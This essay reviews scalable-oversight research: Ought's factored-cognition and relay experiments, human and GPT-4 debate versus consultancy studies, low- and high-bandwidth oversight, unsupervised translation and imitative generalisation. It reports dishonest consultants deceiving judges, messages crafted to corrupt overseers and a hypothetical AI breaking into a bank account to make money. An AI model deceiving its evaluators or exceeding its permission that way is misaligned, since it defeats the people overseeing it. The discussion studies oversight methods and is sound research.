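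In the first two experiments, teachers could send as much as they liked. Words alone and pictures alone worked about equally well, and a mixture worked best. When the material was harder, teachers compensated by sending more, at least in the first experiment.

In the third, the limit was ten words or two pictures. Ten words are about 60 characters, the length of the rule in the invented summary. Students' median accuracy was 87 per cent. Most either understood the message and did well or did little better than guessing. When the fish varied in four features instead of two, pictures became more likely to fail completely, because students couldn't tell which differences mattered. This effect was only borderline, and the researchers found no such effect for words. When the two types of fish looked very similar, accuracy fell with both kinds of message.

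The limit also changed what teachers wrote. About 40 per cent of their messages included advice on which features to use or ignore, such as looking only at the mouth, when there was no limit, compared with 4 per cent when they had ten words. Someone who has to shorten a summary of the forty reviews would probably drop the same sort of advice, such as that the length of the plot summary doesn't matter, and the receiver would have to guess whether it does.

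The analysis probably overstates slightly how well words worked. The researchers excluded 14 of the 85 teachers who had mastered the rule because their written instructions were inadequate, such as "Look at the tail", and attributed these instructions to a misunderstanding of the task. Some of these teachers may have misunderstood, but a teacher who understood the task could also write a summary too short to be useful. The researchers had also chosen rules that people can put into words, because they expected verbal teaching of other categories to fail entirely. The results therefore can't show whether a labeller's standard has a short description at all.

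### Words that need examples

Even a short, correct rule depends on the receiver understanding its words as the sender does. The sender can rely on the ten characters of "grudgingly" only by assuming that the receiver would recognise grudging respect when she saw it. If the labeller's main habit was to favour wry reviews, "wry" is even shorter, but two careful readers could easily disagree about which reviews are wry. The word "admiring" doesn't help either, because it is the word the summary has to explain.

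The two-part code doesn't count this because it assumes that sender and receiver share a language. Yang and colleagues note that somebody has to design the code for the rules first, and that the design affects the balance between rule and corrections. In English, a rule is short when the feature has a word that everybody uses the same way, such as "wings" or "thorns". When there is no word for the feature, the sender is like the teachers who couldn't see colours and had to describe each object by its place on the field.

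She could explain an unclear word with examples. If "grudging" were itself a rule like the one in the table, in which three of five traits matter, explaining it would take five well-chosen examples. Even if each fitted into a 200-character quotation, which the film-review experiment gives reason to doubt, the five would need 1,000 characters, five times the whole summary's limit.

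## Exchange over several turns: follow-up questions, notes and shared habits

A sender with no room to explain a word like "grudgingly" can wait until somebody asks. Suppose a worker has the 60-character rule that a review is admiring when the critic respects the film, even grudgingly. Review #41 mocks the plot but mentions that the critic has seen the film three times. The worker asks, "Does rewatching a film he mocks count as respect?" and receives "Dreadful, and I'd see it again tomorrow (#23, admiring)". The question and reply take just over 100 characters, while five examples sent in advance would have taken 1,000.

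The exchange is short because the receiver knows what information she lacks. Chu and Shen found the same in their lookup task, where answers were more accurate when the agent with the error code spoke first.

To ask a follow-up question, a worker has to notice that she lacks something. If she feels sure that mockery rules out admiration, she will label the review without asking. Someone who knows the labelled reviews must also still be available to answer. In a strict tree, the sender has already replied and left, and a pointer to her workspace leads only to her notes. If the notes don't mention rewatching, the group has to open the reviews again.

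### Six questions for each judge

In Ought's 2019 experiment with album reviews, the same two experts who knew the text, one honest and one malicious, answered every follow-up question, but each pair of answers went to a new judge with her own limit of 650 characters and six questions.

The experts could not fake a quotation's wording or its position in the text. Position matters because a line of praise near the start means less if the critic's reservations come after it. A judge who knows where a line appears can also ask for the lines around it.

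Six follow-up questions leave little room for each answer. Ought's sample question about the critic's opinion takes 91 characters. If the limit covered everything on the judge's screen, including that question and two expert answers of 100 characters each, she would have 359 characters left. Each follow-up and its answer would then have to share about 60 characters, or ten words.

Follow-ups also added a lot of work, because each one opened a new contest. If a judge used all six, and so did the six judges below her, the tree would have 6 + 36 = 42 sub-questions. Ought reported that a tree with 42 sub-questions was unfinished after more than two months, though it doesn't describe the tree's shape.

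Ought had expected good questions to emerge as people played, got feedback and tried to win. Some interesting tactics did emerge, but many fitted only the rules of this game and the album reviews. Ought concluded that a few people should spend concentrated time on strategies and that a background in probability and logic would help. Ought named four strategies:

- Claim Validation, by Erol Can Akbaba: split each answer into separate claims, and have the experts give evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better.
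- Malicious Credences, by Liam Donovan: ask the experts how probable it is that each answer is the better one and which parts of it are likely to mislead, then ask for the evidence that should change the judge's mind most.
- "What procedure should I use?", by Paul Christiano and William Saunders: always ask the experts how to decide between the two answers, and then do what they recommend.
- Factored Justification, by Saunders, or Factored Explanation, by Mati Roy: have the experts write out both arguments in full before anyone judges, much as in the 2020 experiment.

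Ought thought that none of these was sufficient alone. As Ought describes them, none has the judge ask for a comparable case, such as another review that the experts would describe in the same way. The third comes closest to passing on a standard, since the experts have to state a method. But a method in words is a summary, so it has the same problem with words like "grudging". The fourth removes follow-up questions.

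### Judges who never read the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, kept the same judge for the whole exchange. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Each debate was about a science-fiction story of 27,700 characters on average. The judge saw a question about the story and two possible answers, one of them correct, but did not read the story. Two debaters who had read it each defended one answer.

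The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time. After that, the judge could comment or ask questions, and the debaters replied in turn. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotation, and the software highlighted genuine quotations. A round could therefore reveal at most 1.8 per cent of an average story. The judge stated her probabilities after each round and decided whether to continue. Her score was

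log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* was the probability she finally gave to the right answer and *t* the number of times she had chosen to continue. For a judge who was 90 per cent sure, another round was worth its cost if it made her about two points surer.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so a round had the same total limits in both conditions. Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0. By the end, the judge had seen quotations covering 3.5 per cent of the story in a debate and 5.8 per cent in a consultancy.

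These judges read far more than Ought's did, since the debaters wrote about 3,600 characters in an average debate, more than five times Ought's 2019 limit of 650. The results show that a person can judge a long text from a small part of it when she can ask for more, but these judges saw the whole exchange rather than only one step.

The researchers went through the wrong judgments and tagged their causes. A case could have several, and the table gives the main ones.

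| Cause | Wrong debates (%) | Wrong consultancies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52 |
| Honest side didn't present important evidence | 46 | 20 |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest side | 38 | 20 |
| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 29 | 24 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25 | 8 |
| Honest side didn't respond to the opponent | 21 | 0 |
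| Judge misread the question | 17 | 4 |
| The question itself was faulty | 13 | 4 |
| The answer needed large inferences beyond the text | 4 | 8 |

The percentages are consistent with 24 wrong debates and 25 wrong consultancies, so one case changes them by about four points. In debates, the most common cause was that the honest debater had useful evidence but didn't send it, which more rounds or better questions might have fixed. Very few errors happened because the story only implied the answer. But each question had an answer that every annotator with unlimited reading time had found, so the debaters usually had something definite to quote, whereas the labeller's standard for the forty reviews provides nothing as definite.

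### Asking for the missing passage

In one published debate, the judge asks for more context and a debater can't fit it in. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story *The Cool War*, sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats. The wrong answer was that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans, and the debater defending it quoted Pashkov as favouring "any disturbance close to the United States".

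The judge asked this debater for the whole section around the line, and asked again a round later. The debater replied that the section was 429 words long and the limit was 250, though both numbers must be characters, since the limit counted characters. The debater then sent as much as would fit. The opponent quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans on the seat of a stolen car. The judge's confidence in the right answer rose from 60 to 99 per cent, reasoning that this evidence came later in the story and that nobody had contested it. In a consultancy on the same question, where the only expert argued for the wrong answer, the judge got it wrong.

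When a passage is slightly too long for one message, the sender can put the rest in the next round. But two debaters could quote only 500 characters per round between them, so a 5,000-character film review would take ten rounds, and the forty labelled reviews would take 400.

### Whether the questions helped

Michael and colleagues let judges speak because of problems in their pilot debates, where judges had to stay silent. Debaters kept going over the same points and couldn't tell whether they had settled them. Judges stayed confused about basic matters, and honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. They give no accuracy figures for these pilots, so the benefit of letting judges speak is an impression rather than a measured result.

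In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human judges who read a debate between two language models, without asking questions, were right 88 per cent of the time. Judges who could question a single consultant were right 78 per cent of the time, and people who saw only the question and the answers 60 per cent. Having an opponent in the exchange seems to have helped more than being able to ask questions, although the two setups differed in both respects.

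A sender who repeats herself also wastes a follow-up question. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, 35 per cent of the text GPT-4 quoted as a debater had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3 per cent for human debaters. Judges complained that they struggled to get new quotations from the model. They were right in 78 per cent of these debates and 80 per cent of the consultancies with GPT-4, so having an opponent made no measurable difference to their accuracy.

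A worker who passes on an example has no reason to deceive, so the honest consultant is a closer comparison than the debater. Michael and colleagues found that dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40 per cent of the time. If half of the consultants were dishonest, the overall accuracy of 74 per cent means that judges with an honest consultant were right about 88 per cent of the time, slightly more often than judges of debates. They might have done better if they had known that their consultant was honest.

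*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a similar difficulty for protocols meant to improve on plain conversation. Its two studies compared open consultancy, in which a human judge talks to the model she is evaluating, with several ways of assisting the judge. None of the assisted groups did better overall. The researchers note that debate's earlier successes were against consultants who argued for the right answer only half the time, and that they know of no published protocol that beats open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

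### Later debates without a hidden text

Some newer work on debate no longer hides a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees the problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, so she has to check what she can see instead of finding out what a text contains. This setup is less like passing examples, where the receiver's main difficulty is what she can't see.

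In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also used no hidden text, but one of their conditions tested whether people can apply what they learn from one case to another. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them were likely to know well. In the basic version, a person chose between two statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each turn in the debate was at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate and fell from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent with a single consultant.

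In the transfer condition, the final question was about a different part of the same subject. For example, a person might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed should find the second question easier. After the debate, 58.4 per cent of answers were right (95 per cent confidence interval 49 to 67), so the result might be due to chance.

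Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, because accuracy was almost the same as when the question matched the debate. But the interval for the difference between the two conditions runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is also consistent with no transfer. The debaters were also told to argue consistently from a general position on the subject, so readers could learn the general fact directly instead of inferring it from a case.

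### Relay: notes for a stranger

In Relay, participants took ten-minute turns working on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by programming. After each turn, the next participant found the notes in a shared document and the code in an editor. She could not ask earlier participants questions, so they had to guess what she would need.

According to Ought, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, spending about 47 hours in total and solving four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for one of these problems. The average problem received seven attempts, or 70 minutes, but 15 of the 40 had fewer than five attempts. Many problems therefore remained unsolved partly because too few people had worked on them, so the low number of solutions is weak evidence of how well notes convey understanding.

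Ought thought that three habits helped. Players spent part of their ten minutes preparing the next person's turn, for example by restating the problem more simply. They wrote tests for parts of the solution. They also kept a list of tasks, marking which were ready to start and which still needed to be more concrete.

Tests are examples that one worker passed to the next. One Project Euler problem asks in how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. A player could work out by hand that 5 has six such sums, such as 4 + 1 and 2 + 2 + 1, and leave the line "ways(5) == 6" in the code. Like a film review with its label, that line gives a case and its correct answer, but in only 12 characters. The next player doesn't need to know why the answer is six, because she can run the test to see whether the program gets it right.

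In the longest relay, 41 players worked on Pandigital Step Numbers, a problem about numbers in which adjacent digits differ by one and all ten digits appear. They made good progress, but one wrong line stayed in the code to the end. The program kept a record of the digits it had seen, and that line marked the first digit as unseen. Only one ten-digit number of this kind exists, 9876543210. A program with this bug should find none, because it would need to see ten different digits in the nine remaining places. A single test on ten-digit numbers, where the answer is 1, would probably have exposed the mistake.

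Tests work here because the computer can apply the rule to a new case and compare the results. In the film-review task, a note such as "review #23 is admiring" gives the next worker a labeled case but no program to run on #41. She can still use the note to check a rule she writes down, although somebody has to read #23 to see whether the rule labels it correctly.

Notes also took time to read. One player recalled opening a document of about ten pages and sometimes spending the full ten minutes reading what others had tried. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the whole problem. In some relays, participants spent whole turns tidying the document. At 240 words a minute, a person can read 2,400 words in ten minutes, or about 14,000 characters, which is slightly less than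 three film reviews.

Ought named three reasons why the failures might not be due to splitting up the work. Participants differed widely in skill, and some couldn't have solved the problems alone. Most were strangers, so players couldn't be confident that the earlier code was free of bugs, and sometimes it wasn't. Fewer people took part repeatedly than in the Mosaic sessions, which mattered because people usually needed several attempts to learn that the group did better when they made small contributions and improved the next person's position, instead of solving as much as they could themselves. Ought began running relays with regular teams to deal with these problems.

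### What regular teams carried between tasks

People who repeatedly work together learn things that their messages don't contain. For the SAT sessions, Ought wanted a mostly fixed group that could become expert at splitting questions and improve its strategies over time. The participants discussed strategy in a chat during a session and built a shared strategy document over several weeks. Relay also got a chat for discussing strategy.

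Ought also wanted norms, rules that everyone follows without restating them in each workspace. Its example is a worker with time left in the budget for her part of the tree. She could use it all, or return it if she doesn't see how to use it well. Whoever gave her the budget can plan better knowing which to expect. Participants had proposed norms in the strategies document, but by the end of 2018 they didn't consistently agree with or follow them.

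In an online discussion, Stuhlmüller confirmed that Ought had so far run small experiments with people who already knew the research background, including how amplification works and what problem it is meant to solve. He planned to move from volunteers to contractors. When Ought then advertised for contractors for factored evaluation, it wanted people who would stay for at least a few months, because they would need time to build up skill.

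Michael and colleagues held regular feedback sessions in which participants discussed debates that had gone wrong. Judges learned there to ask for a longer version of a quotation by its line numbers, or for a passage from a part of the story that a consultant had avoided. They also learned to tell the consultant how they thought the story went if the opposite answer were true, since even an honest consultant would then look harder for evidence against that version. With GPT-4, they learned to ask for the text around quotations it had already given.

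A norm against lying also formed without any instruction. The researchers told judges only to work out which answer was marked as correct, but judges usually decided strongly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. A debater who knows this has a reason to be careful that a newcomer lacks, but the transcript of any one debate doesn't show the norm or who knows about it.

### Short names for odd shapes

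Psychologists have used repeated reference games to study how partners develop such habits. In the version that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs published in 1986, two people separated by a screen each had the same twelve cards, which showed abstract figures made of geometric pieces. One person, the director, described the figures so that the other, the matcher, could put them in the right order. They did this six times, with the figures in a new order each time.

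Directors used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the last. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stretched out in front, and by the end called it "the ice skater". At six characters a word, the descriptions shrank from about 250 characters to about 50, so a 400-character message would hold one description from the first round or eight from the last.

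Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2020) collected more than 15,000 messages from pairs who played a similar game online. Pairs settled on very different names for the same figure, and each pair then kept to its own. Words that initially set a figure apart from the others were more likely to stay in use. Speakers tended to drop whole phrases at a time, after their partner had shown understanding.

These partners used follow-up questions to agree on a name, and then no longer needed the questions. But both could see all twelve figures throughout, so "the ice skater" was like a pointer to something the matcher could look at without further description. Two workers could build up short names for kinds of review in the same way only after both had read some of the same reviews. "Another #23" would then be a very good message, but to a worker who has never read #23 it is only a label, and she would have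 to open the review to use it.

The names also don't work as well for people outside the pair. Schober and Clark (1989) had a third person listen to the director and the matcher and arrange the same figures. These listeners heard every word, but they were less accurate than the matchers. They couldn't stop the director when they were confused, and the pair moved on as soon as the matcher had understood. A person who reads the record of an exchange between two experienced workers is in a similar position, as is a machine learning system that trains on the record.

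### Whether shared habits break the isolation

Ought isolated its workers so that each worker's screen would explain what they did next. Shared habits weaken this link. If everyone returns unused time, the same screen still leads to the same action, and a system trained on enough recordings can learn the habit. A private name such as "another #23" is worse, because one pair may take it to mean grudging respect and another pair may take it as a joke about the director. The same screen then leads to different actions for reasons that don't appear on it.

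A character limit also restricts only what a participant sees on one screen, so they can see more over several assignments. In the unfinished tree of 2019, participants averaged about nine assignments each. Nine turns as a judge at 650 characters would total 5,850 characters, which is longer than a film review. This is only a rough illustration, because some of the assignments must have gone to experts, who could read the full text anyway. People who stay for months will see much more of the material than any one screen allows.

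Experimenters have set different limits on what participants may bring to a task from outside it. Carro and colleagues had each person judge a single debate, so that one couldn't influence the next. In its 2020 experiment, Ought discarded judgments by people who reported knowing more than their screen showed. Michael and colleagues let habits develop but tried to keep out knowledge of the stories. A participant could judge only one question about each story, and feedback sessions covered only stories that everyone had finished with.

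The last rule works well when the skill of judging is separate from the material. A judge who has learned to ask for longer quotations still knows nothing about the next story. But in the film-review task, the standard that the workers need is itself a habit of judging, and it comes from the forty reviews. A team that worked on those reviews for a month might label the forty-first correctly because its members had read enough of them, even if their messages conveyed nothing about the standard. To test whether the messages conveyed it, an experimenter could give them to newcomers and compare the newcomers' labels with the team's. The newcomers would be overhearers who couldn't ask questions, so some of their mistakes would come from that and not from what the messages lacked.

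## The dispute over knowledge spread across many examples

A month with forty film reviews is little training compared with that of a translator or a mathematician, who learns from thousands of cases over years. In 2018, people who followed Ought's approach argued in blog posts and comment threads about whether a group could draw on such training when its members see only small messages. They relied mostly on worked examples, and the closest anyone came to an experiment was three rounds of a game about a picture.

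### The exercise halfway through the book

In Stuhlmüller's hard case, the exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook, a student might have to prove that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *n*. A student who has done thirty similar exercises will probably try factoring, which gives (*n* − 1) × *n* × (*n* + 1). The factors are three consecutive numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even.

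Stuhlmüller suggested using nested pointer structures in place of the student's experience. These structures would include the fact about three consecutive numbers, which would help workers check the proof. But they wouldn't lead anyone to factor the expression, as the student learned to do from the thirty exercises. The group would have to try every way of rewriting the expression that the workers could think of, and Stuhlmüller was willing to accept that extra work.

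He proposed treating ordinary language similarly. An English speaker can say whether two English sentences contradict each other, but workers can't do this for a language none of them know. The group would instead build up the meaning of each sentence from the meanings of all possible pairs of its sub-phrases. Stuhlmüller acknowledged that finding the right breakdown is much harder than judging the sentences.

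Some older symbolic AI programs took a similar approach to translation, turning a sentence into a logical form and generating a sentence in the other language from that. They were very expensive to build because people had to supply all the knowledge explicitly, and in the 2000s researchers largely moved on to statistical systems that learned from large collections of translated text. If the older programs mainly lacked written-down knowledge, the extra computation that Stuhlmüller would accept helps only if the workers can themselves extract that knowledge from texts.

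### Low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth oversight

William Saunders pointed out that people discussing such groups had two different systems in mind. In both, an overseer is a person who answers questions and delegates parts of them to copies of herself. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to handle a request in ordinary language, and can read as much of the material as she has time for. A low-bandwidth overseer can respond only to inputs from a fixed, finite set, and must pass anything larger along unread.

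In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano felt fairly safe about a set of 10⁸ inputs and fairly unsafe about one of 10³⁰. Saunders estimated how much material this allows on one screen.

| Material | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary phrases from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
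| Image in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Ten words is about the length of the rule "Admiring when the critic respects the film, even grudgingly." Ought's 400-character screen holds about 65 words, which by the same conversion allows about 10⁵¹ typical texts. Saunders thought that the experiments Ought was planning plausibly belonged on the high-bandwidth side. They could still reveal something about the stricter version, because overseers who fail a task when they can read more will also fail it when they can read less.

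Inputs are kept small partly because this makes automation easier. If the set of possible inputs is finite, someone could record the overseer's response to each one in a lookup table and use the table in her place. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that many copies of such a table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

The other reason is protection against attacks, which are messages that make a person stop cooperating. One corrupted overseer could pass an attack on to others, and a larger group is more likely to have a member who meets one. Christiano wanted to search for attacks in advance. He estimated that one person could write about 200,000 test questions a year, at one every 30 seconds, and ten people about two million. He suspected that choosing the questions with a little care would turn up attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling.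 That would make a search equivalent to 100 million random questions feasible, but nobody could search 10⁵¹ questions this way.

According to Saunders, the drawback is that the system no longer learns to reason from humans. People first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI then learns from that. Anything an overseer can do only when they see the whole task is lost.

One commenter found the distinction messy, because even overseers with 15 minutes each would have to do a lot of explicit reasoning, and breaking a mathematics problem into steps doesn't make a person act less like a human. The commenter added that if implicit knowledge gave better results, and a larger group couldn't close the gap, this would be a giant hole in the approach. Wei Dai agreed that the difference is one of degree. But he said that the less each overseer can read, the less people's intuitions about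 large groups of humans apply, and that a low-bandwidth group has to reason explicitly even where its members think intuition would do better. The commenter later moved to a more intermediate position, expecting tiny tasks that would need "insane amounts of structure".

The commenter's point about the gap can be tested by giving larger and larger groups the same task and seeing whether they catch up with a person who sees the whole task. The security argument also rests on an empirical assumption, that short inputs contain few attacks, and Christiano gave only his intuition for it.

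### The translator's skill

Christiano credited Dai with the example of a translator who can use what she has learned only by translating whole sentences. Dai compared the translator's skill to the connection weights deep in a large neural network, which respond only to the kind of input that trained them. If workers see only fragments of a sentence, none of them can use this skill, and the group has to rebuild it as explicit linguistics.

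The group can then be only as good as the linguistics it uses. If linguists are wrong about a concept, every worker makes the same mistake, so having several people answer each question won't reveal it. Dai also pointed out that machine learning in 2018 could learn to translate but, as far as he knew, couldn't learn to apply linguistics well enough to recreate that ability. A system that learns by splitting the task might therefore first have to master something harder than translation. Christiano agreed that this is a general restriction on his method.

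Dai worried most about what the same loss would do to an AI's helpfulness. An assistant who tries to be helpful and to leave the user in control has to guess what the user means, and much of that judgment is as hard to put into words as a translator's. A sentence often looks unambiguous to someone with a shallow grasp of the language, so workers with small inputs would read requests too literally without noticing. He gave the example of asking an AI to make money and having it break into his bank because it doesn't know he would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence, which he thought a capable system could easily avoid, and distinguished it from an AI working against its user. They agreed that a group could lack the relevant knowledge but disagreed about how dangerous that would be, partly because they differed over what counts as safe.

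Large language models now translate between many pairs of languages at a competitive standard, although nobody designed their training around translation. This supports Dai's premise that the skill can come from a mass of text without explicit linguistics, but doesn't show that explicit linguistics would fail. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, translated whole documents better in several steps than in a single step. The text wasn't divided among the steps, so this result doesn't show what workers could do with fragments.

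### Twenty words

Christiano thought a naive approach would probably work. Workers would turn the source text into a representation of its meaning and then turn that into the target language, using richer representations as the group grew. To find the meaning of a phrase, they would ask whether it is an idiom, which sentences in a database contain similar constructions, and whether a proposed meaning fits those uses. His confidence came from a game in which somebody names a task that seems hard to split and he suggests a way to split it, and he said it seemed very hard to get stuck.

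Dai asked Christiano to work through one case and chose a 20-word sentence for its subtle ambiguity. It says that some of the undisciplined children in a man's class "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano's worker tries every way of cutting the sentence in two. For each cut, she asks for the plausible meanings of each part and then of the two combined. Other workers do the same with each part.

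Christiano noted that the full tree is exponentially slow. If workers answer every question afresh, a sentence of *n* words takes 3ⁿ⁻¹ questions about phrases, or about 1.16 billion for this 20-word sentence. Reusing answers greatly reduces the work, because the sentence has only 210 different phrases and 1,330 ways to join two neighbouring ones. At 90 seconds per join, that would still take about 33 hours, not counting the database searches and the second half of the translation.

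He sketched one way to split the sentence, just before "couldn't", and described roughly what kind of meanings would come back. The sketch gave one reading, but he guessed that Dai had another in mind, in which the undisciplined children tended not to be able to sit still. He wasn't sure the group could find that reading without searching a very large database or nearby meanings that a writer might have confused with the first. A fluent reader can suspect the second reading because she sees the whole sentence. Dai later wrote that the reply wasn't as detailed or complete as he had hoped, and that the field badly needed explicit worked examples.

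Christiano had also played a similar game with pictures, in which two debaters try to convince a judge about what an image shows. One might claim that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and support this with a claim about two lines that meet at an angle. If the debaters end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could quite easily win. The debaters in this game already know which features identify a cat, whereas the task with the labelled film reviews is to find the features that matter.

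Dai also asked how a group would learn from its mistakes. When a neural network translates a sentence badly, training adjusts all its weights, each according to its share of the error. A tree of workers has no obvious equivalent. Suppose the group labels review #23 "not admiring" and then learns that the labeller called it "admiring". A worker may have misread a passage, or a merger may have dropped the line that mattered. Another participant in the thread suggested starting from the right final answer, asking how each sub-answer could have changed to make the result more correct, and repeating this down the tree. That takes about as much work as building the tree. Dai doubted that it would work, because several different changes could each explain the same error. The participant replied that the same problem arises in training a network, where many small corrections are used to deal with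 it. They didn't settle the question, which matters for learning from labelled examples because each label is feedback of this kind.

### Knowledge from outside the group

Christiano's fallback was to accept the loss of this knowledge. After enough splitting, the original person becomes what he called an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions. He hoped many copies of her could still become arbitrarily good at reasoning, even without particular expertise. They would need a good policy for using outside information, and could store what they learned. He thought that if the method works at all, there was about an even chance it would rest on a small core of reasoning that people understand explicitly, rather than a messy one learned from humans.

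Dai had two objections. If the workers contribute little except literal-minded steps, it isn't clear why a group of them should learn the skill from outside sources when ordinary machine learning could learn it directly. Learning from outside experts also brings back the original choice, because a large exchange might corrupt the expert and a small one won't convey everything she knows.

In the film-review task, the labeller can no longer answer questions, so the forty labels are the only outside evidence of her standard. A policy for using them well would have to include a way of learning from examples.

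### The meaning of "qapla"

Two years later, in *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020), Christiano described a form of the problem that he did not know how to solve. He imagined training a language model on large amounts of English and Klingon, an alien language from *Star Trek*, with no translations and no bilingual speakers. The model would become fluent in both languages and would presumably know a good deal about what Klingon sentences mean, but nobody could train it to translate, because no human could judge which of two English explanations of a Klingon sentence is better.

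Debate doesn't easily help. Suppose one model claims that "qapla" means "great success" and another claims it means "minor success". The debaters could cite passages where the word occurs, but each passage is only weak evidence, and to interpret it they would have to agree on what the other words mean. They might not even be able to find the passages. Christiano compares this to a person who can translate between Spanish and English but can't recall all the documents where she learned a particular word.

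Evidence that is decisive in bulk can be almost undetectable in small pieces. For example, suppose "great success" and "minor success" start out equally likely, and each passage multiplies the odds in favour of "great success" by 1.05. A hundred independent passages give odds of about 130 to 1, but two give only 1.1 to 1. A worker who reads one passage should report 51.2 per cent. If she rounds that to 50, as most people would, her report adds no information, and if a hundred workers do the same, the whole effect is lost. Real passages also aren't independent, since the meaning of each depends on other uncertain words.

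In 2018, Christiano had proposed database searches for this kind of question. The later case is harder, because none of the humans involved knows Klingon and the debaters have to find the evidence themselves. Still, he now called the problem a core open question for alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want) and said he knew of no approach that would keep working as models improved.

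Working out what the labeller meant by "admiring" is a smaller version of the "qapla" problem. Forty reviews show how she used the word, but each may give little evidence of whether she counted grudging respect as admiring. Unlike the Klingon researchers, the workers can read the reviews and start from the word's usual meaning.

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation for Understanding Animal Communication* gives two conditions under which translation without paired texts is possible. The translator must be able to estimate how likely a sentence is to be a translation from the other language, and most altered versions of a correct translation must be implausible by that estimate. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* applies the approach even when the two collections of text needn't share subjects or structure. It was motivated by a project that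 is collecting sperm whale calls. Both works concern when a translation can be found, while Christiano's difficulty is how a person could check what a model has found.

### Imitative generalisation

Christiano's tentative answer was to train a second model, a helper, to explain Klingon phrases. People would use its explanations to guess the next word in Klingon texts, and training would reward the helper when their guesses improved. Someone could then use the same helper to judge translations. A commenter objected that the helper could pass this test without explaining anything, for instance by giving the Klingon word for "pineapple" when that was the next word. Another commenter suggested having the models write a whole dictionary. Christiano replied that a dictionary doesn't easily capture most knowledge of a language, since a person with a Spanish–English dictionary is a mediocre translator.

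Beth Barnes, who worked on the general method with Christiano at OpenAI, explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021). Her example is a collection of labelled dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. A neural network may learn that white pixels at the bottom mean "husky", and then mislabel a husky standing on grass. A person would think "husky" more likely means a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, even though both rules fit the photographs equally well.

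The method searches for a text *z* of labelling instructions that maximises

log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

*P*(*z*) is how plausible people find the text *z*, and *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability they give to the correct label *y* of item *x* when guided by the text. The sum runs over all the labelled items. The score has the same form as the two-part code, with plausibility to a human in place of length. Once the search has found the best text, people use it to label new photographs, and another model learns to imitate them.

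With forty film reviews, plausibility can easily decide which rule wins. Suppose the grudging-respect rule leads readers to give the correct label a probability of 90 per cent for each review. Another rule calls a review admiring if it names the director in its first paragraph, and by coincidence it leads readers to give the correct label 95 per cent. The labels favour the second rule by a factor of (0.95/0.9)⁴⁰, or about 9, so the first rule wins only if people find it more than about nine times as plausible. With 1,000 reviews and the same percentages, the factor would be about 3 × 10²³, and people would have to accept that the director's name mattered.

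No human has to read the whole collection. People judge which of two texts is more plausible, or use a text to help them label one item. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, and the search then runs over all the data. In a comment on her post, Barnes said the aim is to approximate what people would conclude if they could take in all the examples. The resulting text may be far too long for one person, so she suggests that a group of workers or a debate could help people find the parts they need. Workers labeling review #41 would then only have to look up the relevant instructions.

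Filan (2021) interviewed Barnes about using the technique to strengthen debate. She had explained in the same comment thread that, without such a text, a debate about anything the model learned from a large amount of data would need branches as large as the whole training set wherever the question came up. In the film-review task, this would mean rereading all forty reviews for every sub-question that depends on the labeller's standard.

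The method still depends on someone being able to put the knowledge into words. Barnes thinks that explaining how to recognise dog breeds is probably much harder than showing a person examples, and that written instructions may not match unconscious pattern recognition. She suggests adding pictures for dogs, but doubts that this would work for subjects such as protein folding, which people have not learned to judge by eye. Searching over long texts is also hard, because small edits give no smooth signal of which direction is better. She calls the idea a research proposal, not yet an algorithm. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) also states that important details still needed working out.

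Training a model directly on the group's answers is another way to bring such knowledge into the system, but people cannot then read what the model has learned. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, ran a contest in early 2022 on the wider problem of getting models to report what they know. Its *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals and 32 prizes, and describes most of the proposals as exploring approaches the centre had already considered.

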